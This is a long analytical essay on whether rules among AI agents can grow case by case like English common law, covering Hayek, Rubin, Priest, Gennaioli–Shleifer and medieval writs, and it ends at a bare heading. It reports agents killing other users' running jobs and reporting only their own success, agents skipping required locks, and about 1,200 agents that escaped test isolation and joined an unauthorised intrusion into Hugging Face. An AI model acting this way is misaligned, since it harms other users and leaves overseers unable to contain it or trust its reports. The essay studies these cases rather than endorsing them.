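# Whether institutions for AI agents can accumulate, as common law did, or must be designed in advance

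## What it means for agents' institutions to accumulate

AI agents are programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps, using software tools and with little human direction. Companies now run many of them in the same codebases, on the same machines and in the same markets, so there has to be some way to settle which agent may do what. For example, two coding agents, which write, run and test software, might share a machine with a single graphics processor (GPU). One is running a job on it and the other needs it now. There may already be a rule, such as a queue managed by a scheduling program. If there isn't, the agents may work one out, such as running the shorter job first, and follow it the next time. Or the second agent may kill the running job and start its own.

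Agents that need the same resource sometimes follow a rule set in advance, sometimes make their own, and sometimes take the resource from whoever is using it. Course slides from UT Austin describe a rule set in advance, in an Anthropic experiment where a team of agents wrote a C compiler. An agent claimed a task by adding a file with the task's name to the shared code, and if another agent had already done so, the two files conflicted and the later agent had to try again. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents sharing one machine made their own rule. One agent proposed breaking ties by task number, and another later invoked that as the established practice. Takeovers are common too. *CLASHBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 268 cases in which a task already under way held something that an agent needed for a new task. In 44.5%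 of runs, the agent finished its own task and left the other one broken. One agent, told to start a training job, found the GPU in use by a live process, ended that process and reported only that training was running. The existing task was always an ordinary program, so the figure covers only cases where the other side could not object or bargain.

Improvised arrangements like the tie-break might build up, through repeated correction and written records, into a working body of institutions. Many writers hold that English common law, which judges made case by case, grew in this way. The alternative is that someone has to lay down the rules before the agents meet.

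The case for accumulation is that nobody can foresee the disputes, and the parties to a dispute know things about it that no planner does. Sternberg's *Spontaneous Order* (2025) counts law among the orders that emerge from the dealings of many dispersed individuals without a coordinator. Cosmos Institute's *The Division of Judgment* applies the idea to AI. It describes a gathering of five hundred people whose agents propose meetings and strike small bargains for them, and compares this to eighteenth-century Scotland, where commerce outgrew feudal institutions and still worked. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports a similar view among engineers. When the software company Cursor set hundreds of agents to work on a single project, the team's first instinct was that planning ahead would be too rigid, because nobody could see at the start how best to divide the work.

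Those who favour design worry about speed and purpose. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, want guardrails set in advance because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for people to intervene. They cite as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that most accounts blame on automated trading. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that improving the behaviour of individual agents does not settle how different agents will deal with one another, which requires shared protocols external to them. On the question of purpose, Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points to an incident of July 2026. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated during security tests found a way to communicate and developed conventions and a division of labour. Around 700 of them took part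 in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had developed institutions of a sort, which served ends that no operator had chosen. Törnberg nonetheless grants that institutions also emerge from interaction, and that nobody can design them once and assume that they will work.

### Rules, precedent and enforcement

The usual definition of an institution comes from the economic historian Douglass North, whose *Institutions* (1991) describes institutions as "humanly devised constraints" on political, economic and social interaction. It divides them into formal rules, such as constitutions and property rights, and informal constraints, such as customs and taboos. His Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), added a third component, how a society enforces both. Without the word "humanly", the definition fits agents well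 enough. An institution is a rule, norm or commitment that outlasts the occasion that produced it and shapes later conduct, together with whatever upholds it. A rule states in general terms what someone may or must do ("do not end a process that you did not start"). A norm is a shared expectation that may never have been put into words, and a commitment is a promise that one party makes to another. A deal that the two agents at the GPU strike and then forget is not an institution.

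An accumulated institution grows out of many decisions on particular cases, without an overall plan. In a designed institution, someone sets the rules and procedures before the cases arise.

A precedent is an earlier decision that a later decider treats as a reason to decide a similar case the same way. Common-law courts follow the doctrine of *stare decisis*, under which precedent binds them or at least guides them strongly. A court can still distinguish a precedent, which means declining to apply it because the new case differs in a respect that matters. Suppose that agents once settled that short jobs go before long ones, and that the long job in today's dispute has already run for nine hours and would lose all its progress if it stopped. An agent that distinguished the earlier case would keep the old rule for jobs still waiting but would not interrupt running jobs. This makes the rule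 narrower and better fitted to the facts, which merely repeating it would not do.

Enforcement is whatever makes breaking a rule costly or impossible, from a lost reputation to a program that blocks the act.

The claim that agents' institutions can accumulate is therefore three claims, about rules, precedent and enforcement. Rules accumulate if they grow in number, are corrected, and continue to shape what later agents do. Precedent accumulates if decisions in particular cases affect later decisions, which extend or distinguish them. Enforcement accumulates if agents develop their own ways to penalize breaches. Evidence for one of these claims does not always support the others. Kumar and colleagues saw agents make rules and cite them, but left for later work whether agents punish those who break them. Xie and colleagues found that an instruction not to disturb existing tasks reduced the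 number of takeovers but did not end them, so the rule existed but was too weakly enforced. Cursor's agents coordinated their work through a shared file and were each supposed to take a lock before changing it. Lin reports that some changed the file without taking the lock, and another account from Cursor notes that more prompting did not help. The compiler agents, by contrast, had excellent enforcement, because their shared repository always refused a second claim, but no refusal produced a reason that could help decide a different case.

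Institutions can also accumulate without improving, so agents that interact under the same rules could accumulate a large body of bad law. On North's account, most societies in history got "stuck" with institutions that could not handle new problems, and formal rules tend to serve whoever had the bargaining power to write them. For AI systems, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists entrenchment and the unintended exclusion of agents that do not conform as hazards of norms that form from the bottom up.

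### How coding agents remember and forget

Whether any of the three can accumulate depends first on what an agent carries from one dispute to the next, which by default is very little. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model receives text describing the task and writes out a proposed action, such as a command. The program carries out the action with some tool, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again. The model can work directly only with the text that fits in its context window. That working context is gone when the session ends, and the next session starts from whatever text the program supplies. Persistent memory means records that an agent can read in later tasks or sessions, after the working context is gone.

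Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how memory works in the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents work on open-ended goals for eight hours a day. Each session begins with a prompt that contains the agent's identity, tools, current goal, recent chat and memory file. The agent acts one step at a time, and after 40 actions it must decide what to add to the file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary. Some of the lost information only causes the agent to repeat work. A worse problem is that several rounds of summary can strip the uncertainty from a conclusion, so the agent treats it as settled.

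During a game with hidden saboteurs, an agent named Claude Code had a technical failure, and the other agents voted it out. A human administrator explained the next day that the fault had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them later wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Anyone who consulted that record would find the verdict but not the correction. This kind of compression probably harms precedent more than it harms rules. A rule can survive as a single line, but distinguishing a case requires its facts and the reasons for the decision, which a summary drops.

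Writing more down does not solve the problem. The Village agents produce onboarding guides and lists of lessons learned but seldom go back to them, and they learn the same lessons again even though they can search the project's history. Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a study in which agents could leave written artifacts in a simulated world. The artifacts made knowledge more stable where later agents read and reworked them, but did little where they went unused.

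An instruction file is a crude but effective way to keep coding agents from neglecting records. The agent reads this text file, commonly named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session, so nobody has to think of looking for it. Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* describes such a file as gathering patterns and pitfalls from session to session. The file sits in the project's repository, the shared store of its files and every change to them. Several agents can work on one repository at once, often each in its own working copy. To add its work to the common version, an agent typically opens a pull request, a proposed change that a human or an agent must then accept or refuse.

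Agents can fail badly at closing pull requests. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), swarms of 80 agents spent twelve hours building a game. The swarms running two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Newer models closed most of theirs. Closing a pull request is the closest thing in an agent's work to a court's decision, because it settles a particular case and can leave the arguments on record.

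Enforcement is a further difficulty. As North put it in game-theoretic terms, cooperation tends to pay when the players meet repeatedly, know one another's past conduct and are few. Agents can fail all three conditions. Anthropic notes that they come to market with no reputation to lose and "no colleague who remembers them". Törnberg notes that operators can copy them, replace them or run them under changing identities, which leaves no lasting target for a sanction. Törnberg would hold the person or organisation that runs the agent responsible and keep records of what the agent did. The operator can also change an agent's model overnight without changing its instruction file, so a rule written after one model's mistakes continues to guide another model that may never have made them.

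### Between design and accumulation

Few real institutions are wholly grown or wholly designed. The economist Friedrich Hayek preferred orders that grow spontaneously to orders that planners construct. Timothy Sandefur, a lawyer and legal theorist, objects in Cato Unbound's *Four Problems with Spontaneous Order* that the difference depends on the observer's point of view. Within a company, a new policy on paperwork is a construction, since an executive thought of it and imposed it. Within the whole economy, the same policy is one small experiment among thousands. The US Constitution was a written plan by a group of experts, but it also took over a common law that had been growing for centuries. Hayek acknowledged that nobody has ever designed a whole system of law, and that judges deliberately improve the rules they inherit.

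Sandefur's other example is an architect who, on a Hayekian's advice, waits a year to see where students walk before laying the paths of a campus. By then the students have changed, and the same advice would have the architect wait again each year. At some point somebody has to decide where the paths go. Sandefur concludes that calling an order spontaneous gives no reason to leave it alone.

Bruce Caldwell replies that people recognize the difference between constructed and spontaneous orders when they see it, even if they struggle to put it into words. John Hasnas offers a test, which is whether the order has a final decision maker. If it does, it is constructed. The test is useful but gives an odd result for an instruction file. Such a file may have grown one correction at a time without a plan, yet a maintainer has final authority over every line. Hasnas would therefore have to call it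 constructed, though it plainly accumulated.

Sandefur's argument shows that the two kinds of order differ by degree, with no sharp line between them. We can still ask whether a given rule came before the cases or out of them, and whether anybody planned the body of rules it belongs to. But advocates of accumulation cannot credit it with the platform on which the rules grew. The agents that settled on a tie-break by task number did so inside an auction, with a ballot and a memory, that researchers had built for them. Designed arrangements can also be partly the result of past mistakes. After the shared file failed, Cursor's engineers gave their agents fixed roles, with planners to create tasks, workers to carry them out and a judge to decide after each cycle whether to go on. They had also designed an integrator to resolve conflicts, but removed it when it caused more delay than it saved.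 Lin concludes that the right amount of structure lies "somewhere in the middle", which the team found by trial and error.

Rules can be designed or accumulated whether agents or humans write them. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), AI agents draft a constitution for themselves, with provisions on copying agents, self-modification and something like consent to changes in an agent's own parameters. These rules are still designed, because they precede any dispute. A human programmer who adds a line to the instruction file after each accident, by contrast, is accumulating rules. Even common law's place on the scale between design and accumulation is open to argument. In *Developing Hayekian Insights on Social Science*, diZerega (2025) writes from within Hayek's tradition and thinks it is a mistake to class common law with markets and science as a spontaneous order.

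### Agents' own rules and human courts

"Common law for AI agents" can also mean human judges applying human law to the people behind the agents. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) draws on the common law of agency, which covers those who act on another's behalf. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* recommends the same source because judges update it as new situations test its principles. The first difficulty with this approach is identity. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), before a court can decide who pays for a harm, it has to establish which agent caused it, and then which user, laboratory or cloud provider is behind that agent.

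This law may well accumulate, but it would do so through human courts and human enforcement, so its success would be weak evidence that agents can do the same among themselves. It would also settle different questions. If the newcomer kills the job on the GPU, a court might decide a year later whether its operator owes the other operator damages, but the rules between the agents determine which job runs tonight. The dispute is over how those rules grow, whether agents or people write them. A judgment can still affect the machine indirectly, if an operator who loses a case revokes the agent's permission to end other users' processes.

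## The theory that judge-made law improves through repeated disputes

Accumulated rules can be bad, so the case for accumulation needs a process that corrects them. Hayek, in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, looked for it in what a judge has to do to decide a dispute. A few years after the first volume appeared in 1973, American economists and lawyers looked for it in litigants' self-interest. Later writers turned to how judges handle precedents, and they too had human courts in mind, as Hayek and the Americans did.

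### Hayek on rules found through cases

Hayek's argument starts from the premise that no lawgiver can gather what people know about their own changing circumstances. Sternberg adds that more computing power would not help much, because some of this knowledge is tacit (people can act on it but can't state it) and collecting the rest would take constant surveillance of everyone in the market. This part of the argument is weaker for AI agents, since an operator can log every command an agent runs. But the log doesn't record what the people behind the agent want or how much a delay would harm them.

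For Hayek, the task of law is therefore to mark boundaries, so that people know which things are theirs to use and which they must leave alone, and can plan within those limits. Law can't protect every expectation, because nobody could adapt to anything new if everyone had to keep doing what others expected. A shopkeeper may count on customers coming back, for example, but they are free to go elsewhere.

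Judges work out where the boundaries lie by deciding cases. By the time a dispute reaches a judge, both parties have acted on their expectations and one of them has been disappointed. The judge asks which expectation was reasonable given established practice, not which outcome would be best for society. Suppose a judge had to decide whether the newcomer at the GPU was allowed to end a job that had run for nine hours. If agents on that machine had always let running jobs finish, the newcomer broke an unwritten rule.

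A judge who uses precedents in this way has to separate the features that mattered in earlier cases from the accidental ones, and so has to state a general rule. Hayek therefore thought that case law was more abstract than enacted law, contrary to the usual view. He cites the eighteenth-century judge Lord Mansfield, who held that common law consists of "general principles, which are illustrated and explained by those cases".

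Each new rule is also an experiment, because a rule that settles one conflict may cause another. If a rule protects running jobs from interruption, for example, agents might start pointless jobs just to hold the GPU, and a judge will then have to decide whether the protection covers those jobs. Only trial and error can show whether the actions a set of rules permits will conflict.

Hayek did not think that this process always corrects itself. He wrote that case law is in some respects "a sort of one-way street" and can get stuck in ways that only legislation can fix. A judge can't simply drop a settled rule that turns out to be bad, because people have relied on it and it would be unjust to apply a new rule to what they have already done. A legislature can announce the new rule first and apply it only to the future. Case law may also adapt too slowly to wholly new circumstances. But Hayek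 thought legislation was most often needed because the judges had come from one class. Nearly all the judges who made the law on servants and tenants were once employers or landlords, and the rules reflected their views. Correcting such law can mean revising whole sections of it, which no single decision can do.

Barry (1982) points out that Hayek also relied on government to enforce the rules. So the best-known defender of law that develops gradually assumed that two designed institutions would support it, a legislature and an enforcer. His account also depends on judges conscientiously looking for the rule behind the practice, and economists are reluctant to base a theory on that assumption.

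### Why bad rules reach court more often

Economists started from a claim by Richard Posner, an American legal scholar and later a judge, that the common law is by and large efficient. An efficient rule makes the total cost to everyone as small as possible, whoever bears it, so it may be unfair. Posner explained this by saying that judges are so insulated from pressure that efficiency is the main consideration left to them, but this convinced few economists. In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest each proposed an explanation in which the judges' aims hardly matter. *Judge Made Law* (Rubin 1998) recounts both models and what became of them.

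Rubin's model starts from the fact that most disputes settle out of court, and only those that reach a judge can change the law. Suppose a customer sues a supplier for 100 under a rule that favours the supplier, and the court is equally likely to keep the rule or replace it. A trial costs each side 10. The customer can expect to gain 40 from a trial (half of 100, less 10) and the supplier can expect to lose 60. Both do better with any settlement between those figures, so they settle and the rule stays in place.

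Now suppose that both expect to have the same dispute many more times, and that the present rule is wasteful. Replacing it would save the customer 200 in future and cost the supplier 120. A trial is then worth 140 to the customer but costs the supplier only 120, so no settlement suits both and they go to court. If the present rule is the efficient one, replacing it would save the customer 120 and cost the supplier 200. The customer would then accept anything above 100 and the supplier would pay up to 160, so they settle. Wasteful rules therefore go before judges more often than efficient ones.

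Priest argued that this happens even among parties who will never meet again, because bad rules make individual disputes larger. Suppose each side puts its own chance of winning at 60%, and a trial costs each of them 10. A dispute over 50 settles, since the plaintiff expects to gain 20 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose 30. In a dispute over 200, the plaintiff expects to gain 110 and the defendant expects to lose only 90, so they can't agree on a settlement. The gap between the awards they expect grows with the amount in dispute, while the cost of a trial stays the same in this example.

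Suppose, for example, that the losers challenge a bad rule in 40% of periods and a good rule in 10%, and that judges decide at random, so half of all challenges replace the rule. In any period, a bad rule then has a 20% chance of being replaced and a good rule a 5% chance. A bad rule lasts five periods on average and a good one lasts twenty, so the good rule is in force 80% of the time. The law never settles on the good rule, though, and keeps returning to the bad one. Robert Cooter and Lewis Kornhauser reached a similar result in 1980 with a more elaborate model, in which some efficient and some inefficient rules are in force at any time.

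The judges can even lean the wrong way. If *c* is the chance of a challenge in each period and *r* the chance that a challenge succeeds, the good rule's long-run share of the time is

*c*(bad) × *r*(bad) ÷ [*c*(bad) × *r*(bad) + *c*(good) × *r*(good)].

If judges replace 30% of the bad rules that come before them and 70% of the good ones, the good rule still holds 63% of the time. Judges would have to be four times as likely to replace a good rule as to replace a bad one to cancel the effect of selection.

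The result depends much more on who can sue. Suppose a bad rule costs each of a thousand people 5, and a lawsuit costs 100. Together they lose 5,000, but none has a reason to go to court alone. In the table, judges still decide at random, and only the chance of a challenge changes.

| Who can sue | Chance of a challenge to the bad rule | Chance of a challenge to the good rule | Time under the good rule |
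|---|---|---|---|
| Losers under both rules | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Losers under the bad rule are scattered | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| The same, and losers under the good rule are well organised | 5% | 40% | 11% |
| Losers under the bad rule cannot sue at all | 0% | 10% | 0% |

In the last row, the good rule may hold for a while, but once a judge replaces it, nobody ever brings it back. For a similar reason, diZerega does not class common law with markets. Anyone can buy or sell and so help set a price, but only judges discover the law, and common law has nothing that corresponds to a price. The rate of litigation, which Rubin or Priest might say works rather like a price, reflects only the losses of people who can sue. DiZerega points out that common law long treated slavery as lawful and could coerce people it did not admit as equals.

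### Repeat players and entrenched precedents

Even where everybody can sue, some parties care more than others about what the rule will be in future disputes. An insurance company is in court constantly, while an injured pedestrian may go only once. Lawyers call parties like the insurer repeat players. In the example of the customer and the supplier, suppose that only the supplier expects future disputes. The customer will still accept anything above 40, and the supplier will pay up to 120 to avoid the risk of losing a rule that suits it. They settle every time, so the rule survives whether it is good or bad. The supplier can also let a case go to trial when it expects to win and wants the precedent.

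Jack Hirshleifer generalised the point in 1982, arguing that law comes to favour whichever side can most easily organise and pay for litigation, even if the rule that side wants is inefficient. In *Common Law and Statute Law* (1982), Rubin accepted this and gave up the sharp contrast between good judge-made law and statutes written for special interests, since interest groups can use either. On this view, common law looked efficient because most of it developed when groups were expensive to organise. Rubin and Martin Bailey later argued that plaintiffs' lawyers, who profit from litigation itself, had shaped modern American tort law, the law on compensation for injuries.

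The usual reply is that statutes are no better protected from this kind of pressure. Michael Crew and Charlotte Twight concluded in 1990 that common law was less open to it than statute law. That is a reason to prefer accumulated rules to those of a legislature that lobbyists can influence, but it doesn't show that accumulated rules tend to improve.

William Landes and Posner raised a different problem in 1979, which is that a failed challenge may strengthen the precedent. Suppose that a new rule has a 50% chance of surviving its first challenge and that each failed challenge halves the chance that the next one succeeds, to 25%, then 12.5%, and so on. About 29% of new rules would then survive every challenge. The frequency of challenges would affect how soon the law settles, but not which rule it settles on. A system that began with the bad rule would end with it 58% of the time, even if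 losers challenged the bad rule four times as often as the good one. Few courts can be this rigid, but the example shows how much the selection argument relies on judges taking the tenth challenge as seriously as the first.

Rubin himself concluded in 1998 that the evolutionary models had failed to explain why common law should be efficient, perhaps because it was less efficient than Posner thought. Sokol argues in *Rethinking the Efficiency of the Common Law* (2019) that a general pressure towards efficiency should show up in most areas of the law, and that it doesn't. Zywicki notes that writers have used litigants' efforts to explain both the common law's historic efficiency and its more recent move away from it. Since the same explanation covers both outcomes, another factor is needed to predict which to expect, and Zywicki looks for it in the historical conditions under which judges produced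 the rules.

### Biased judges who add facts

In Rubin's and Priest's models, a successful challenge replaces one rule with another. Common-law judges more often distinguish a precedent, which means making the outcome depend on a fact that earlier judges ignored. *The Evolution of Common Law* (2007), by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, models this practice. The judges in the model favour one kind of party over another, and changing the law takes them some effort. A judge who dislikes the result that a precedent would give can distinguish it, and may do so only to help one side. But if the added fact matters, the law now takes account of something that it used to leave out.

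The dispute over the GPU can show how this works. Suppose the right outcome depends on how much the running job would lose if it stopped and how urgent the new job is. Each is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and all combinations are equally common. The new job should take over when its urgency is greater than the loss. Under the rule from an early decision, the new job took over whenever the loss was below 0.5, regardless of urgency. This rule is wrong in 25% of cases.

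A later judge who favours newcomers distinguishes the precedent, so that where the loss is above 0.5, newcomers must still wait unless their urgency is above 0.6. An unbiased judge would have set that threshold at 0.75, but the share of wrong answers still falls to 21%. Then a judge who favours running jobs distinguishes the other half of the rule, so that where the loss is below 0.5, newcomers may take over only if their urgency is above 0.4. An unbiased judge would have chosen 0.25. The share of wrong answers still falls again, to 17%, although neither judge was trying to improve the law for both sides.

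The law improves in this way only if the judge's bias is moderate. If the judge who favours newcomers had set the bar at 0.2, the share of wrong answers would have risen to 40%, and the law would have been better without the new fact. It also helps if judges lean in different directions, because their errors then partly offset one another. Gennaioli and Shleifer find that the law improves on average as it evolves, though particular decisions can make it worse. They call this result the Cardozo theorem, after Benjamin Cardozo, an American judge who believed that the eccentricities of individual judges balance out.

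For the law to become fully efficient, the biases would also have to cancel at every point where a judge has drawn a line, and judges would have to keep refining the rule until it covered everything relevant. In the GPU example, even two unbiased judges would leave 12.5% of cases wrongly decided, because each has replaced a sloping boundary with a single cut-off. A judge who roughly agrees with the existing rule won't bother to change it, so the law can stop developing while it is still inaccurate. Disagreement among judges distorts the law but also keeps it developing. Agents that all run the same model may therefore be at a disadvantage, because they are likely to share a bias and to agree too readily.

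Overruling a precedent means throwing it out, which is very different from distinguishing it. In a companion paper on overruling, Gennaioli and Shleifer find that it makes the law unstable and that the rules rarely converge to efficiency. In the GPU example, suppose that judges may only move the original cut-off for the loss. Those who favour newcomers set it at 0.7, and those who favour running jobs set it at 0.3. The rule swings between the two and is wrong 29% of the time at either setting. More litigation cannot bring the error rate below 25%, because nobody has added the second fact. Gennaioli and Shleifer also find that this conclusion still holds when they add the selection of disputes, which Rubin and Priest relied on to explain why law improves. So if accumulated law improves, it probably does so mainly because judges refine old rules, and less because they replace them.

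### Case law against statute

None of this shows that accumulated law is better than statute, but *Case Law versus Statute Law* (2008), by Giacomo Ponzetto and Patricio Fernandez, compares the two directly. In their model, judges disagree with one another but are partly bound by precedent, so each can move the law only part of the way towards the rule he or she prefers. Over time, case law converges towards more efficient and predictable rules. Statutes do not converge in this way. Ponzetto and Fernandez conclude that case law is the better system when the efficient rule stays the same, even if the legislature represents the public better than any single judge does.

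A simplified version shows why. Suppose that a rule is a number, such as the maximum time an agent may hold the GPU, and that judges' preferences scatter around the best value. Each judge moves the existing rule 20% of the way to his or her own preference. After many cases, the rule is a weighted average of many opinions, and its standard deviation is only one third that of the individual judges' preferences. A legislature that writes the rule afresh uses only its own preference. Even if that preference varies half as much as a judge's, the resulting rule will typically be further from the best value.

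However, precedent makes the law slow to adapt. If the best value suddenly changes, these judges need about three cases to close half the gap, while a legislature could close all of it in one step. If the judges kept 95% of the old rule each time, the law would be steadier, with one thirty-ninth of the variance, but closing half the gap would take between thirteen and fourteen cases. The comparison also assumes that the average judge is right. If all the judges err in the same direction, the law converges on their shared error, which was Hayek's worry about judges drawn from a single class.

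Designed rules can also reduce the number of cases through which law develops. *Standardized Enforcement* (Gennaioli, Perotti and Ponzetto, 2014) models the introduction of a standard contract where biased judges can distort enforcement. The standard contract leaves judges less room to do this than precedent does, so trade expands at once. But it also crowds out the open-ended contracts whose disputes would have developed the law. Giving agents a fixed form for reserving machines could have a similar effect. Most conflicts would disappear immediately, but nobody would learn much about arrangements the form didn't cover.

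### What courts don't see

Gillian Hadfield argued in 1992 that judges could not move the law towards efficiency even if they wanted to, because the rule in force affects which cases reach court and so gives them a biased sample. Suppose a rule forbids agents from interrupting a running job. Agents that obey it wait, sometimes losing a lot of work, and produce no dispute. A judge sees only the agents that broke the rule. To know whether the rule was good, the judge would also need to know how much work the waiting agents had lost.

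Rubin and Priest's theories partly answer this, because they don't require judges to learn anything. The agents that lose most by waiting have the most reason to contest the rule, so the rule can improve even if judges decide at random. This helps less with Gennaioli and Shleifer's argument, which depends on judges picking out the facts that matter. A more practical answer for agents may be that a scheduling program can record every wait as well as every dispute, so whoever decides could also look at the waits that nobody disputed. Human courts have seldom had such records. This works only if somebody keeps the records and the decider reads them.

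Mario Rizzo and Peter Aranson used Hayek's argument against central planning to criticize Posner. If a planner can't gather enough knowledge to run an economy, they argued, a judge can't gather enough to find the efficient rule. According to Rubin, Aranson thought the judge's calculations were equivalent to those that central planning would require. Rubin replied to Rizzo that the same objection might apply to every use of efficiency in economics. Hayek's position avoids the difficulty because the judge only has to establish what the parties could reasonably expect, not calculate efficiency. But to do that, the judge needs an existing practice to consult, and a new population of agents may not have one.

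Another objection is that the law depends on which disputes come first. Oona Hathaway argues in *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001) that under *stare decisis* early decisions shape everything that follows, so the law's present state depends on its history as well as on present needs. For example, two machines with identical agents could develop different rules. On one, the first dispute is between a one-minute job and a job that has only just begun, and the decider sensibly rules that shorter jobs go first. On the other, the first dispute is about a job that has run for nine hours, and the decider, just as sensibly, rules that whoever started first may finish. Later disputes are then seen as exceptions to whichever rule came first, and programmers split up or combine their jobs to suit it. After a year, changing to the other machine's rule would take a lot of work, even if that rule was better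 from the start.

Mark Roe, another legal scholar, thinks path dependence leaves law well adapted, though not perfectly so. Judges can also soften its effects by distinguishing new cases from earlier ones. On either machine, they could eventually reach a rule that considered both the length of the new job and the progress of the old one. This reply is fairly strong where the early rule was merely incomplete, but weak where it rested on a mistake, because each distinction treats the original decision as sound and adds another layer that depends on it. Overruling would remove the mistake but cause the instability that Gennaioli and Shleifer describe, which brings back Hayek's case for correction by a legislature.

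### What the theory needs

These arguments apply to agents only if similar disputes recur. The models count time in disputes, and a handful is not enough. In the example where the good rule holds 80% of the time in the long run, a system that starts with the bad rule has about a 55% chance of having the good one after four periods and about 75% after ten. Agents could get through ten disputes in a morning, but the disputes have to be alike enough for one to guide another, and the agents have to stay similar for long enough to benefit. How often disputes recur matters for designed rules too, since in Louis Kaplow's analysis it largely determines whether a rule is worth writing in advance.

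The decisions must also leave a record that later decision-makers use. In Rubin's model, a private settlement does not improve the law, however fair it is. The kind of improvement Gennaioli and Shleifer describe also requires the record to keep the facts of each case, which agents' summaries tend to omit.

For judge-made law to improve through repeated disputes, someone must have the authority to settle each dispute, and later deciders must give the decision weight. Hayek thought that where existing practice gave no answer, a new rule was likely to become established only if someone had the task of finding one. Precedent does not necessarily require a superior court. Erin O'Hara suggested in 1993 that judges follow one another's precedents because colleagues will ignore the decisions of a judge who ignores theirs. This works among judges who sit for years and want their decisions to last.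 An agent that decides one dispute and then loses its memory lacks this incentive, so it would probably need an outside rule requiring it to follow precedent.

Finally, those who lose under a rule must be able to challenge it again. They have to notice the loss, connect it with the rule, and have a way to contest the rule that is less burdensome than the loss itself. An agent whose job was killed may no longer be running, so its operator has to complain on its behalf. But an operator who sees only a failed job may not know that a rule caused the failure.

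## How English common law was built

By the late twelfth century the English king had the authority to settle disputes, and judges, sheriffs and prisons to exercise it. The highest court did not hold that its own past decisions bound it until some seven hundred years later. In the meantime judges made a body of law that nobody had planned, though kings and parliaments designed much of the institutional system they worked in.

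### Henry II's writs and judges

*The Forms of Action at Common Law* (Maitland, 1909) describes an England full of local courts at the start of the twelfth century. Each shire had one, as did each hundred (a subdivision of a shire) and many lords. The landholders who attended made the judgments, but their task was to decide which party had to prove its case, and how, rather than to weigh evidence. Under a procedure called wager of law, a man who denied a debt might have to swear that he owed nothing and bring a set number of neighbours to swear that his oath was clean. If they all repeated the formula correctly, he won. Other disputes went to ordeal or to battle.

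The king's court dealt mainly with the king's own rights and the tenants who held land directly from him. For a price, the king would also help other people by issuing a writ, a letter that ordered a lord or a sheriff (the king's officer in a shire) to do justice. Before Henry II became king in 1154, clerks worded each writ to fit the case, and Maitland found no "studious respect for precedent" in them.

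Henry turned the favours into standard forms. Anyone could get a writ if they could pay and their complaint fitted its wording. One of the most important writs, novel disseisin, was for people who had recently lost possession of land. The sheriff gathered twelve neighbours, and a royal judge asked them whether the defendant had put the plaintiff out unjustly and without a judgment. If they said yes, the plaintiff got the land back, and who really owned it could be settled later in a slower action. Henry's advisers had decided in advance what would be asked, who would answer and what order would follow. Novel disseisin was therefore a designed institution, though its parts were old. William the Conqueror had already used sworn neighbours to find out who held what.

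Henry's criminal legislation used sworn neighbours too. The opening clause of the *Assize of Clarendon, 1166* (Internet Medieval Sourcebook) required twelve men from every hundred and four from every village to report suspected criminals on oath. Henry could change a rule without waiting for a suitable case, as he did when *The Assize of Northampton (1176)* added the loss of the right hand to the loss of a foot as the penalty for failing the ordeal of water.

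In 1176 Henry II sent eighteen judges around the country in six groups. A few royal judges now heard disputes everywhere, and could apply in Yorkshire what they had worked out in Kent. Henry planned the circuits, but the judges developed their common practice case by case.

The writs came from different ages, and some were left over from forgotten political struggles. Later lawyers liked to credit the whole system to a wise founder, which Maitland thought was a natural mistake for people who had to make sense of the writs in order to use them. Henry could not have ordered all land disputes into his own court, because lords had a right to hold courts for their tenants. Maitland suspects that Henry presented his reforms as mere protection of possession. The royal court then drew business away from its rivals because it could offer a jury, which they could not, and because it could enforce its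 judgments, an advantage Maitland mentions only in passing.

### Who could make a new writ

In the middle of the thirteenth century, the judge Henry de Bracton wrote that there would be as many forms of writ as there were kinds of action. The Chancery, the king's writing office, could devise a new writ for a new kind of wrong. In 1258 a group of barons took control of Henry III's government and restricted this power. Under *The Provisions of Oxford (1258)*, the chancellor swore to seal nothing "except a writ of course", meaning a routine one, without an order from the king and the councillors present.

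The barons were open to new remedies. In their own petition of that year, which appears in the Ames Foundation's *The Age of Property*, they asked for a new writ, or something equivalent, to stop childless widows from selling land that should have gone back to the family that gave it. They seem to have objected to the king making law without them. Louis IX of France, acting as arbitrator, annulled the Provisions in 1264, but the Chancery didn't recover its old freedom. Maitland explains that the judges and clerks had grown conservative, and that Parliament was suspicious of anything that looked like legislation without its consent.

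Parliament loosened the restriction in 1285. The relevant clause, reprinted in Chest of Books' *The Statute In Consimili Casu*, required the clerks to agree on a new writ when none existed for a complaint but one did exist for a similar case "falling under like law and requiring like remedy". If they couldn't agree, according to *Statutes of the Realm*, the matter went to the next Parliament, where experts in the law would settle it. So Parliament designed a procedure for extending the law by analogy, one case at a time, and kept the hard cases for itself. It also extended the law directly in the next chapter of the same statute, which made novel disseisin available for such things as tolls, fishing rights and the right to gather nuts and acorns in a wood.

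It is uncertain how much the clerks did with their new power. Maitland says they used it very cautiously. Lawyers long believed that it gave rise to the action on the case, a flexible writ in which plaintiffs set out the facts of their own complaints. The modern law of negligence descends from this action. The historian T. F. T. Plucknett challenged the belief in 1931, and many historians now think the action grew out of the practice of the royal courts in the fourteenth century. If they are right, the procedure designed for creating new remedies mattered less than the practice that judges and litigants developed.

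### Records without binding precedent

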